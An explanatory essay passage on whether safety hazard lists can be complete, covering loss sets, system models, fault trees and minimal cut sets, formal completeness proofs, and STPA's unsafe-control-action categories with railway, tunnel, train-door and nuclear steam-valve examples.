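# Complete hazard lists relative to chosen losses, a system model or a level of detail

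## What does it mean for a hazard list to be complete?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for the ways a system could do harm, ideally before any harm occurs. Engineers have used it since the 1950s on missiles and aircraft, and later on chemical plants and nuclear reactors. It usually produces a list of dangerous conditions, with the possible causes of each and what the designers have done to prevent it. Anyone who relies on such a list will want to know whether anything is missing. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, calls this the completeness question and splits it in two: have you thought of everything, and if you have, how do you know? The second part is harder, and it may look hopeless for an AI system that people can put to almost any use, but the difficulty depends a good deal on what "everything" means.

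### Losses, hazards and causes

Industries define "loss" and "hazard" differently. The definitions here come from Leveson and Thomas (2018), a handbook on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control). A *loss* involves something that stakeholders value and is unacceptable to them, such as a death, a polluted river, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in a worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. The handbook distinguishes hazards from losses because hazards are the part designers can do something about.

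A *cause* is anything that can bring about a hazard, such as a hydraulic leak, a flawed requirement or a distracted operator. Brake failure is a cause, and the corresponding hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, for whatever reason.

All of this presupposes a *system boundary*, which analysts choose. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) shows how that choice changes the hazards of the same automatic door. If the system is the door alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. If the system includes a building around the door, people may be unable to get out in a fire. If the door is part of a train, it may open between stations. Analysts then work on a *system model*, a description of the parts, their links, the boundary and the possible behaviour. Their reasoning omits whatever the model leaves out.

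The list matters most when it becomes part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the argument typically lists the hazards, gives evidence that the design eliminates or controls each one, and concludes that the system is acceptably safe. That conclusion also requires the premise that no important hazard is missing from the list, because evidence about the listed hazards does not show that an unlisted one is controlled. *Safety Case Development*, a paper on industrial practice, therefore treats the completeness of safety analysis results as a separate problem.

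### Absolute and relative completeness

A list would be *absolutely complete* if it covered every way in which the real system could do harm. Nobody knows how to establish that. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reviewed a large study of reactor accidents and found completeness "in a mathematical sense" conceptually impossible for the kind of analysis it used. They also thought this a superficial answer, since nobody had claimed to treat every possible accident sequence. They proposed instead reasonable assurance that the analysts had omitted only small contributions to risk, and they counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. This standard is sensible but awkward, because meeting it requires a bound on the risk from things that nobody has thought of.

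Another approach is *relative completeness*. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2016) advises analysts to state an objective criterion, show that they have listed every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion does not cover. For methods that start from outcomes, the criterion has three parts.

A hazard list can be complete relative to a *loss set*, the list of losses that the analysis undertakes to cover. Leveson's loss set for a spacecraft bound for an icy moon has seven entries, including killing any organisms native to the moon and interfering with other missions, both of which a team with a narrower view of loss would have left out. Each hazard is then labelled with the losses it can lead to, which makes some gaps easy to spot. In the published list, no hazard is labelled with the loss of native organisms,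 although contamination of the moon from Earth is a listed hazard and plainly threatens them. A reviewer can catch that slip by comparing the loss set with the hazard labels, but the comparison can't reveal a loss that nobody wrote down.

Completeness also depends on the *system model*. STPA's model, called a control structure, shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not typically capture physical proximity or the spread of fire. A hazard list can therefore be complete for a control structure and still omit a fire that spreads from one equipment cabinet to the next.

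Completeness also depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning how much detail the model contains. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes a limit of resolution, below which the analyst assumes no knowledge of what the parts are doing. The STPA handbook lists "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" as a single hazard at one level, and divides it into ten at a more detailed level that includes deceleration, acceleration and steering.

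In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin analysed the rules by which German non-state railways run trains on quiet single-track lines without signals. Their starting vocabulary has two kinds of object, trains and blocks of track, and three relations: a train is in a block, may occupy it under central responsibility, or may occupy it under local responsibility. For two trains and one block, this yields 256 statements, which shrink to a couple of dozen once equivalent ones are merged, few enough for people to read them all and pick out the safety requirements. They found six, for example that if one train is in a block, no other train may occupy it under central responsibility. Violating any of the six is a hazard. The resulting hazard list is complete relative to the starting vocabulary, but it leaves out derailments and cars stuck on level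 crossings because that vocabulary has no terms for them.

Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, replied to Ladkin in the same email discussion that the more effort goes into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the world, and the more likely the safety problems are to lie outside the analysis. Ladkin had pointed out that firms now routinely deliver software demonstrably free of run-time errors, which people once thought impractical. That is a real achievement, but it does not answer Rae's objection, because a run-time error is a fault inside the formal description. Ladkin's advice to look for what the criterion misses answers it better, though that search has no completeness test of its own. Rae also wanted evidence that companies build better systems with such methods, and not just cases that the proponents had chosen and judged themselves. The railway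 study, which is such a case, shows that a relatively complete list is possible but leaves open how much it improves safety.

### A definition, and what follows from it

The idea can be put precisely. Let $M$ be a system model. A run of $M$ is a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ that the model allows, covering the system and as much of its surroundings as the model includes. Let $L$ be the states in which one of the chosen losses has happened and $H$ the states on the hazard list, and suppose that no run starts with a loss and that each run stops at its first one. Then $H$ is complete for $L$ and $M$ if every run of $M$ that ends in a loss in $L$ first passes through a state in $H$:

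$$\text{for every run } (s_0,\dots,s_n) \text{ of } M:\quad s_n \in L \;\Rightarrow\; s_i \in H \text{ for some } i < n.$$

The hazard has to come strictly before the loss; otherwise "someone has drowned" would be a complete hazard list for drowning. The level of abstraction needs no separate symbol because it is built into the states of $M$. By definition, a hazard leads to a loss if the environment is bad enough. Completeness works in the other direction, requiring that each loss have some hazard before it.

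Suppose a swimming pool's loss set contains only drowning, and its hazard list contains only *a person is under water and cannot surface*. If "under water" includes someone floating face down, every drowning in the pool passes through that state, so the list is complete.

The entry for a swimmer staying underwater does not cover electrocution, which can kill someone whose head is above the surface if a faulty underwater lamp makes the water live. The entry also doesn't identify causes, such as cramp, a blow to the head, hair caught in a drain or a toddler left unwatched. A list of causes could go on for pages and still be incomplete. Missing causes matter less, however, when a safeguard aimed at the hazard can work against them too. For example, a lifeguard who watches for anyone staying under does not need to know why they are there.

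The definition has three consequences, all slightly uncomfortable.

*Shrinking $L$ makes completeness easier.* With fewer losses there are fewer runs to check, and if the loss set is empty, the complete hazard list is empty too. The pool's owner can leave electrocution out of the losses. No theorem forbids this, and Leveson holds that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, "only a set that the system stakeholders agree is important to avoid". Sometimes an authority decides, as when the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four specific hazards.

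*Shrinking $M$ does the same.* If electrocution is a loss again but the model leaves out the wiring, no run of the model ends in electrocution, so the one-line list is again complete. Vesely and colleagues show how such an omission can mislead designers. Suppose the events inside the model's boundary have probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, and the events just outside it about 1 in 10,000. The designers duplicate the equipment inside, which reduces the probability of failure there to 1 in 1,000,000. The ignored events are now the main source of risk, and the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the designers believe, even though their calculation is correct for the system they modeled.

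*A list that counts every state as a hazard is complete but useless.* Adding states to $H$ can never break the condition, so the list of all states always passes. So does "a person is in the water", which a pool can prevent only by closing. Leveson objects on these grounds to defining a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm. An aircraft in the air would qualify, but an air traffic system has to let aircraft fly. The STPA handbook therefore counts only states that the system never needs to enter to do its job. It also bans the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions, because "Aircraft experiences an unsafe state" covers every case without identifying what an engineer should prevent. As a rule of thumb, the handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

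A claim that a hazard list is complete means almost nothing by itself. It means more when outsiders would accept the chosen set of losses, the model resembles the real system, and the hazards are specific enough to design against.

### Working down and working up

Analysts can search for danger from the bottom up or from the top down. In a bottom-up search, they suppose that a component fails in some way and ask what happens to the system. Failure Mode and Effect Analysis is the best-known method of this kind. In a top-down search, they suppose that the system has reached some bad state and ask how it could have got there.

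The first problem with the upward search is the number of combinations. A system of 100 components, each with two ways to fail, has 200 single failures, 19,800 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Vesely and colleagues consider it impossible to identify every failure mode of a reasonably complex system, singly and in combination. A worse problem is that some accidents involve no failed component. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. A list of component failures would not have included this accident, but the hazard "engines stop before the lander is on the ground" would have covered it, although analysts would still have had to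 find the cause.

Working down is also efficient. Vesely and colleagues report that just three fault trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and "fault launch", gave a complete overview of the Minuteman missile system. They also say that, at its lower levels, a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst finds most credible.

Analysts still have to identify the hazards at the top of the list. According to Leveson, no tools exist for this and it takes expertise and subjective judgement, but it is usually not difficult and most mistakes come in the later steps. Her view is easier to accept for aircraft, where everyone knows what a crash is, than for a technology with a short accident record. Working up from commands to hazards can help check the list. According to the handbook, analysts who find a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards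 should suspect that a hazard is missing.

The three engineering methods compared below all use downward reasoning. Nuclear risk assessment also uses a forward search from *initiating events*, disturbances such as a burst pipe that can start an accident.

| Method | What the analysts fix | What is then complete | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One undesired top event, the system boundary, the limit of resolution | The smallest combinations of listed faults that cause the top event (minimal cut sets), given the logic of the tree | Other top events; faults that the analysts did not think of or did not find credible |
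| STPA | Losses, hazards and a control structure | The four categories of unsafe control action, which Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete" | The particular contexts and causes within each category; dangers that the control structure does not represent |
| Nuclear risk assessment | The damage of concern, such as a core melt; the plant model; a list of initiating events | The accident sequences that the model generates from those initiating events | Initiating events and dependencies that nobody modelled |

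## How does a fault tree account for the causes of its top event?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one undesired event, the *top event*, down to the failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1961, under a US Air Force contract, to analyse the Minuteman missile. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, explains that electromechanical parts often failed at the time, and that engineers had no way to analyse all the combinations of failures that might launch a missile by accident. Boeing and AVCO later extended the analysis from the launch controls to the whole Minuteman II missile, and many other industries adopted the method.

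### Building the tree

Analysts start with the top event and identify its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. "Immediate" means that they go back one step at a time rather than skipping to root causes. They then treat each cause as a top event and identify its causes in the same way. They stop at *basic events*, which are usually failures of single components.

Logic gates connect the levels of the tree. With an OR gate, the event above occurs if at least one of the events below does. With an AND gate, it occurs only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues point out that the events under an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is one way for "the valve is closed" to be true. The events under an AND gate jointly cause the event above, as when a plant loses its on-site DC power because both diesel generators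 and the battery have failed.

Working in small steps helps an analyst avoid missing causes. In one of the handbook's examples, device D should pass a signal to device E, and D gets its own signal from either B or C. The top event is that E receives no signal, and its immediate cause is that D produces no output. Either D had an input and failed to respond, or D had no input because neither B nor C sent a signal. An analyst who jumps from "no signal to E" straight to "no input to D" misses the failure of D itself. The two cases cover every possibility because D either had an input or did not. Most gates offer no such guarantee, because a yes-or-no question can't produce a list of, for example, the ways a steel wall might crack.

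When an event could consist of a component failure, Vesely and colleagues prescribe an OR gate with three kinds of fault beneath it. In a *primary* fault, the component breaks under conditions it was built for. In a *secondary* fault, it breaks under conditions it was not built for. In a *command* fault, it works properly but at the wrong time or place, for example when a premature signal closes an arming device. The "No Miracles" rule also forbids analysts to assume that a lucky breakdown will interrupt the accident.

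### The hot-water tank

Thomas reproduces a small tree from the original Bell study. The top event, the rupture of a gas-heated hot-water tank, is the output of an AND gate with two inputs. One input is the relief valve failing to lift (A). The other is an OR gate over three ways for the heating to continue: the temperature device fails to actuate the controller (B), the controller fails to actuate the gas valve (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D).

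A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. A, C and D together form one, but D is superfluous, since A and C already suffice. A *minimal cut set* has no superfluous members. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by writing the tree as an equation, with a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", and multiplying out:

$$T = A\cdot(B+C+D) = A\cdot B + A\cdot C + A\cdot D.$$

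The tank's fault tree has three minimal cut sets, and all of them include A, so the relief valve deserves particular attention. Redrawing the tree in an equivalent form would not change the cut sets.

The same equation gives a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A has probability 0.001 over some period and that B, C and D each have probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, then

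$$P(T) = 0.001 \times (1 - 0.99^3) \approx 0.00003.$$

Independence matters here, because one cause that disabled both the relief valve and the gas valve would make this figure far too low.

Now suppose that corrosion can weaken the tank until it bursts at normal pressure, with probability 0.0001, and that the analysts did not think of it. A working relief valve does nothing to prevent this, and neither do the heating controls. The omitted event, E, is therefore a minimal cut set by itself:

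$$T = E + A\cdot(B+C+D), \qquad P(T) \approx 0.00013.$$

The true probability is more than four times the calculated one. E is a tenth as likely as a stuck relief valve and a hundredth as likely as any of the control failures, yet it accounts for about three quarters of the total. Designers who rely on the tree would also misjudge how much a design change reduces the risk. For example, a relief valve that is ten times as reliable reduces the calculated risk tenfold but the real risk by only about a fifth.

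Omitting a cause distorts the estimate less when the cause belongs under the AND gate. If the analysts had overlooked a fourth way for the heating to continue, also with probability 0.01, the true probability of the top event would be about 0.00004, because the relief valve protects against continued heating whatever its cause. The error from an omission therefore depends on both how likely the missing cause is and which safeguards it bypasses.

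The prescribed OR gate would have revealed the weak tank wall. A rupture can itself be a component failure, so a primary fault of the tank belongs directly under the top event. Vesely and colleagues include this fault in their own pressure-tank example. In it, a pump fills the tank in 60 seconds and a pressure switch should then cut the power, with a timer as backup. Their tree has five minimal cut sets. Two are single failures, one of the tank itself (probability 0.000005) and one of a relay that sticks and keeps the pump running (probability 0.00003). The other three each combine a failure of the pressure switch with a failure of one other component, and together they contribute less than 0.1% of the total probability.

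Students who attempt this exercise often go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, the most obvious possible cause, and miss the relay, which accounts for 86% of the rupture's probability. The relay appears on the circuit diagram they are using, and no exotic physics is involved.

### Proving that a gate is complete

Following the rules makes omissions less likely but does not show that there are none. A group at the University of Augsburg sought a way to prove that no causes are omitted. Schellhorn, Thums and Reif (2002) gave fault trees a mathematical meaning in *Formal fault tree semantics*, and Ortmeier, Thums and colleagues (2004) presented the resulting conditions and theorem in *Combining Formal Methods and Safety Analysis*.

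Their method needs a formal system model, precise enough to settle which runs are possible, including runs in which components fail. Each gate then becomes a claim about those runs. Take an OR gate with the event $Q$ above it and the causes $C_1$ and $C_2$ below. If events have no duration, the gate is complete when $Q$ never happens without an earlier cause:

$$\text{for every run } (s_0,\dots,s_n) \text{ of } M \text{ and every } i:\quad s_i \in Q \;\Rightarrow\; s_j \in C_1 \cup C_2 \text{ for some } j < i.$$

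This has the same form as the definition of a complete hazard list, with $Q$ in place of the loss and the causes in place of the hazards. For an AND gate, both causes must have happened earlier. The full version uses a logic of time intervals to handle events that last, and it distinguishes seven types of gate. Some AND gates require their causes to coincide. Other gates only break an event down into its versions or parts, and their conditions don't refer to an earlier moment.

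The theorem is that, in a tree whose gates all meet their conditions, the top event never happens if, on every run, at least one event in each minimal cut set fails to happen. Suppose the top event did happen. By the condition on the top gate, enough of the events just below it must have happened too. The same reasoning applies at each gate down the tree, until it reaches a set of basic events that have all happened and that form a cut set. That cut set contains a minimal one, whose events have therefore all happened, which contradicts the assumption. Ortmeier and colleagues carried out the full proof in KIV, an interactive theorem prover.

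Whether Bell's tree for the hot-water tank is complete depends on the model. If the modelled tank can burst only from excess pressure, and pressure builds up only when the relief valve and one of the heating controls have failed, then the tree is complete. The theorem then guarantees that a relief valve that always lifts will prevent every rupture. If the model also includes corrosion, it has a run in which the tank bursts even though the relief valve works. The condition on the top gate is then false, and trying to prove it will expose the gap. The method can therefore find a cause that is in the model but missing from the tree. If a cause is missing from both, the proof still succeeds and the omission goes undetected.

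This kind of proof is possible for more than toy examples. In *Formal fault tree analysis*, Ortmeier and Schellhorn (2007) completed one for a railway system with infinitely many possible states. As far as they knew, it was the first of its kind.

Theorem provers have also been used for a different purpose, to check a fault tree's probability calculations. In *Towards Formal Fault Tree Analysis using Theorem Proving*, Ahmed and Hasan (2015) verified the formulas that turn the probabilities of basic events into the probability of a gate's output, and applied them to the solar array of a Chinese satellite. This took about 4,000 lines of proof script and 200 hours. The method rules out arithmetic mistakes when failures really are independent, but it takes the tree as given, so it would confirm the 0.00003 for Bell's tree.

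The list of failures that goes into the model can be complete relative to the signals used to describe a component. Ortmeier and colleagues give the example of a switch with three input signals (it was on, it was off, someone pressed it) and two output signals (it is on, it is off). Each signal may be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Engineers write rules for correct behaviour, for instance that a switch that was off must come on when someone presses it. Each way of breaking a rule is a failure mode, in this case "fails to close". The list is complete when the combinations that satisfy the rules match a separate model of what the switch should do. None of the 32 combinations describes a switch that gives its user an electric shock, because no signal represents shocks.

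### When the hazard needs no failure

The gate condition requires that the listed causes come before the event, but not that they could produce it. For example, a system might have two redundant units, A and B, and be dangerous only if both fail. The right tree has an AND gate, but a tree with an OR gate also meets the condition, because whenever both units have failed, at least one has. The OR tree is conservative, but it makes a sound design appear vulnerable to a single failure.

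To correct this, Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn (2005), in *Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA)*, dropped the gates and tested sets of failures directly. Let $\Delta$ be all the failure modes in the model and $\Gamma$ some of them. The set $\Gamma$ is *critical* for a hazard $H$ if the model has at least one run that reaches $H$ before any failure outside $\Gamma$ has occurred:

$$M \models \mathbf{E}\Big(\bigwedge_{\delta \in \Delta\setminus\Gamma} \neg\delta \;\;\mathbf{until}\;\; H\Big).$$

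A critical set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is critical. For the redundant pair, the only minimal critical set contains both A and B, as it should. Once analysts have found all the minimal critical sets, they can prevent the hazard by preventing one failure in each. They also don't have to formalise the intermediate events, which the Augsburg group had found difficult for entries such as "Timer is started too early".

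The method was tried on the height control of the Elbe tunnel in Hamburg, where overhigh vehicles may use only a new, larger tube. Light barriers can detect an overhigh vehicle but can't tell which lane it is in. Overhead detectors, which watch particular lanes, can't distinguish an overhigh vehicle from an ordinary lorry or bus. The control system combines both signals and stops the traffic if an overhigh vehicle seems to be heading for one of the old tubes.

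The empty set was critical, meaning that an overhigh vehicle could hit the tunnel entrance even when every component worked and none of the listed failures had happened. Two such vehicles only had to pass the first light barrier at the same moment and then travel at very different speeds. The proof attempt found this design flaw because the model described how the controls behaved as well as how they failed.

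Ortmeier and colleagues then added simultaneous passing to the list of failures, because overhigh vehicles have to keep to the right-hand lane anyway. With that change, they proved that each of five failures can lead to a collision on its own, and that no collision is possible without at least one of them. The five include simultaneous passing, a missed detection at the last overhead detector, and a journey so slow that a timer switches the detection off. The list now had 13 failure modes, which made 8,192 possible sets, but 18 automatic checks were enough. Adding failures to a critical set never makes it safe, so once they had shown that the other eight failure modes were harmless together, they knew that every subset of those eight was harmless too.

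This is a strong result about a finite model with 13 named failure modes. The method does not discover failure modes, which Ortmeier and colleagues consider no restriction in practice because engineers have to build the failures into the model anyway. They are right about the proof, but whoever builds the model then has to work out what has been forgotten. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) describes the search for hazards and causes as exploratory and heavily dependent on experts, and notes that many model-based methods start from hazards or causes that someone else has supplied.

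### What a tree leaves out

Thomas criticized ordinary fault trees while arguing for STPA, a rival method, but most of his criticisms are sound. Analysts have to identify a fault tree's top event by other means. Vesely and colleagues advise against choosing one so general that the analysis becomes unmanageable or so specific that it gives too narrow a view, but this advice helps only once analysts have candidates to choose from. Bell's tree covers the rupture of the tank, so someone has to identify gas leaks and scalds separately.

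Thomas also argues that analysts have no systematic way to find the causes at each level. They work from experience and a mental picture of the system, which may differ between analysts, so nobody can check that a level is complete. He cites two published trees as evidence. One, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, omits an air traffic controller failing to notice a conflict alert that appears on the display. The other, for proposed airspace procedures, includes a controller incorrectly checking the difference in speed between two aircraft, but omits a controller not checking it at all.

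Smaller steps would probably have caught both, by splitting on whether the controllers made the check and whether device D had an input. To that extent, the trees show careless use of the method more than a defect in it. But nothing in the method forces an analyst to make such splits, and two trees are too few to show how often analysts go wrong. Formal proof answers the complaint more fully because it replaces the mental picture with an explicit model that anyone can inspect, though only for systems where somebody is willing to write one.

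The lack of a stopping rule is harder to answer. Analysts can nearly always break a failure down further, and Thomas observes that they often stop where the causes are no longer obvious or become too complex, which may be where the important ones are. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want a probability to go down to component failures for which they can get data. Such data exist for relays, but there is no comparable table of failure rates for an event such as "controller believes conflict alert is a false alarm", which the collision-avoidance tree leaves unexplained. Designers who want to prevent that event need to know why a controller would think so, perhaps because the system has given too many false alarms before. Software poses a similar problem. It does not wear out and can cause an accident by following flawed instructions exactly, so a box marked "software failure" doesn't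 show a programmer what to correct.

Fault trees use a diamond to mark an *undeveloped event*, one whose causes the analysts have not traced further. According to Vesely and colleagues, analysts may leave an event undeveloped because it matters too little or because they lack the information to continue. The diamond is the same in both cases, so a reader who wants to know how much of the tree to trust has to ask which reason applies. A cause that nobody thought of does not appear in the tree, even as a diamond.

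Vesely and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism when they restricted a tree to credible faults and denied that it is a model of "all possible causes for system failure". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) repeats the disclaimer almost word for word, with "realistic" in place of "credible". On this view, an omission is a mistake only if the missing cause was credible. This answers the charge that fault trees promise a completeness they don't deliver. But it is a good defence only of omitting causes that the analysts considered and dismissed, and the finished diagram does not distinguish these from causes that never occurred to them. Analysts could remove the ambiguity with little effort by listing the causes they rejected, with reasons.

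The disclaimer also explains why Vesely and colleagues call calculated failure probabilities such as $10^{-16}$ absurd. When the calculated probability is that low, nearly all the risk comes from causes left out of the tree.

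## Which steps of STPA are complete by construction?

Fault-tree analysts search for causes from experience and have no rule for when a level of the tree is finished. STPA replaces part of that search with enumeration. Its four steps are to choose the losses and hazards, draw a control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and find *loss scenarios*, the ways an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. The third and fourth steps each include a list that is complete by construction. The third uses a list of the ways a command can be unsafe, and the fourth uses a list of the parts of a control loop where trouble can start. The rest depends on judgement, including the choice of what to enumerate.

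### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss set is complete because stakeholders decide it is. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, finding out what each one values, and turning each value into a loss, so that "transportation" becomes "loss of transportation". They also advise analysts to write down any losses they have deliberately excluded. But if a stakeholder is missing from the list, that stakeholder's losses will probably be missing too, and nothing in the document will show the omission.

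The labels that link hazards to losses show when a loss has no hazard. They may not show when a hazard is missing, because several hazards often lead to the same loss. For example, Leveson and Thomas list "Aircraft airframe integrity is lost" as a hazard for aircraft. If they had forgotten it, every loss linked to it would still have been linked to the hazard of flying too close to other aircraft, so comparing the list of losses with the list of hazards would not have revealed the omission.

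Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". This step is mechanical, so the constraints are exactly as complete as the hazards.

The control structure takes more thought, and no test shows that it includes every controller. For an aircraft's wheel brakes, Leveson and Thomas start from the constraint that the aircraft must slow down after landing, and give each controller responsibilities that help to enforce it. For example, the crew decide when to brake, and an automatic unit pulses the brakes in a skid. Each responsibility needs commands to carry it out and feedback to act on. The automatic unit needs feedback about wheel speed to detect a skid. Reviewers can look for responsibilities that lack a command or feedback. Analysts can start with as little as one controller,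 one command and one controlled process.

Some mistakes at this stage do little harm. If analysts draw a command as feedback, they won't ask what happens when the command is missing, but they will later ask what happens when the feedback is missing, and should find the same problem. If they leave out a controller altogether, no later step makes up for the omission. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) reports that control structures vary with the analysts' perspectives, and that this significantly affects the outcome. The paper derives a standard control structure for software that reconfigures itself while running. Working through the derivation for a particular system often sent the researchers back to the source documents to confirm details, and they think it makes the analysis more repeatable. That seems likely, though only for systems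 whose control structure resembles the standard one.

### Why four categories of unsafe control action are enough

For every command in the control structure, analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action:

1. Not giving the command leads to a hazard.
2. Giving the command leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

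Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete" without printing a proof, but one is easy to reconstruct. Take a context $c$ and call what the controller does with the command $b$. Either the controller does not give the command, written $b=\varnothing$, or it gives the command with some content $v$ (such as how hard to brake, and on which side), from a start time $s$ to an end time $e$. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(c)$ contain everything that the controller could do with this command in this context without leading to a hazard. If $b$ is not in $\mathrm{Safe}(c)$, exactly one of the following holds:

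$$
\begin{cases}
b=\varnothing & \text{(not given)}\\
b=(v,s,e),\ \text{and } (v,s',e')\notin \mathrm{Safe}(c)\ \text{for all } s',e' & \text{(given)}\\
b=(v,s,e),\ \text{and some } (v,s',e')\in \mathrm{Safe}(c),\ \text{but none with } s'=s & \text{(wrong timing)}\\
b=(v,s,e),\ \text{and } (v,s,e')\in \mathrm{Safe}(c)\ \text{for some } e'\neq e & \text{(wrong duration)}
\end{cases}
$$

An aircraft's automatic brakes can go wrong in all four ways. They may (1) stay off during landing, (2) come on during a normal take-off, when no timing would make braking safe, (3) come on too late after touchdown, or (4) come on in time but release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Braking too weakly belongs in the second category, because a command to brake too weakly would be unsafe whenever it came.

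The proof uses no facts about brakes. It works because each line settles a yes-or-no question that the lines above left open. Splitting a fault tree on whether device D had an input works for the same reason.

The boundaries between the categories depend partly on how analysts describe the commands. If there are separate commands to start and stop braking, releasing the brakes too soon counts as giving the second command too early. In a fuller version of the method from 2013, Thomas formally defined only two types, "provided" and "not provided", and added timing separately. The four categories remain useful because analysts often find more hazardous actions when they have to consider "too early" and "too late" explicitly. Readers should be cautious about the word "provably", because "applied too long" was added to the list only in 2011, after Thomas's procedure had turned up hazardous actions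 that earlier applications had missed.

The proof's main limitation is that it doesn't cover what goes into each category. Leveson and Thomas's table for the brakes has three entries under "giving the command", which are braking during take-off, braking too weakly after landing, and braking harder on one side. An analyst who listed only the first could fill every cell of the table and still miss the other two dangers. The proof also doesn't cover commands that are absent from the control structure. And it applies to one command at a time, so if two controllers' commands are dangerous only in combination, analysts will find the danger only if the context for one command mentions the other.

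### The train doors

To fill the categories systematically, Thomas generated the contexts from the hazards. The example is an automatic door controller on a train, with three hazards:

- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: The doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform.
- H-3: Passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

Thomas writes a hazardous control action as a tuple $(S, T, CA, C)$, where $S$ is the controller, $T$ is the type (provided or not provided), $CA$ is the control action and $C$ is the context. In "the door controller provides the open-door command while the train is moving", the context is that the train is moving. More generally, a context assigns a value to each of several variables, which Thomas takes from the hazards.

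The table for providing the open-door command uses three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. Each has two values, so there are $2\times2\times2=8$ contexts. Thomas merges contexts that differ only in a variable that does not affect the answer, which leaves five rows.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Contexts merged | Is it hazardous to open the doors? |
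|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | 2 | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Either | 2 | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | 2 | No, but opening them too late is |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | 1 | No |

H-1 also refers to the doorway. Thomas leaves the doorway out of this table, where it would not change any answer, but includes it in the table for *not* opening the doors. With four variables there are 16 contexts. The controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing), and it can provide or not provide each of them, so a program would generate

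$$4 \times 2 \times 2^4 = 128$$

candidates before anyone considers timing. Engineers then go through the candidates and delete those that cannot cause a hazard. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise, since the engineers never need to add anything. The guarantee is sound, because the program combines every controller, type, command and context that it has. Any hazardous control action built from those ingredients must be on the list.

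But engineers can still delete the wrong entry. The third row of the table lists opening the doors in an emergency as safe wherever the train has stopped, because people need to get out. That is sensible, but taken literally, H-2 makes opening the doors away from a platform hazardous even in an emergency, when H-3 makes keeping them shut hazardous. Thomas's method can automatically detect such conflicts by looking for contexts in which both giving and withholding a command lead to a hazard. It cannot detect this one because the engineer has already marked opening the doors as not hazardous.

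### How the losses and hazards limit the table

Suppose the train has stopped at a platform, nobody is in the doorway and there is no emergency, but the doors stay shut. Thomas marks this as not hazardous because it leads to none of the three hazards. The passengers will miss their stop, but they are safe. Thomas notes that the entry would become hazardous if the analysis also covered inconvenience to passengers. That would change the losses and the hazards that follow from them, but not the train, its controller or the row in the table.

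An engineer who reads that row and objects that doors should open at stations has found something the hazard list does not cover. Leveson and Thomas recommend this upward check, from commands to hazards. It requires someone to recognise the action as bad without help from the hazard list, which is much easier when the relevant context already has a row.

A variable that appears in no hazard gets no row. Thomas's example nearly has this problem. The 2012 wording of H-2 refers to stations and platforms but not to whether the train is moving. A program that took its variables strictly from that wording would omit motion and generate the context "no emergency, at a platform". Engineers would naturally mark opening the doors in that context as safe, even though it also covers a train still rolling along the platform. Thomas included motion anyway, and the 2013 wording of H-2 includes it. Neither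 version includes traffic on the neighbouring track, which matters to anyone climbing out of a stopped train in an emergency.

Dividing a variable into finer values raises a separate problem about levels of detail.

### A steam valve with sixteen contexts

In the 2013 work, Thomas also applied the procedure to a nuclear power plant, where the answers are less obvious. The command closes the main steam isolation valve, which cuts off a steam generator from the rest of the plant. Operators or automatic systems may need to close it if a tube in the steam generator ruptures, or if the pipe that supplies water or the line that carries steam away leaks. But closing it also removes a route for cooling the reactor, so other systems have to take over. The procedure therefore produces 16 contexts from four variables: the tube, the water pipe, the steam line, and whether the other cooling systems are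 adequate.

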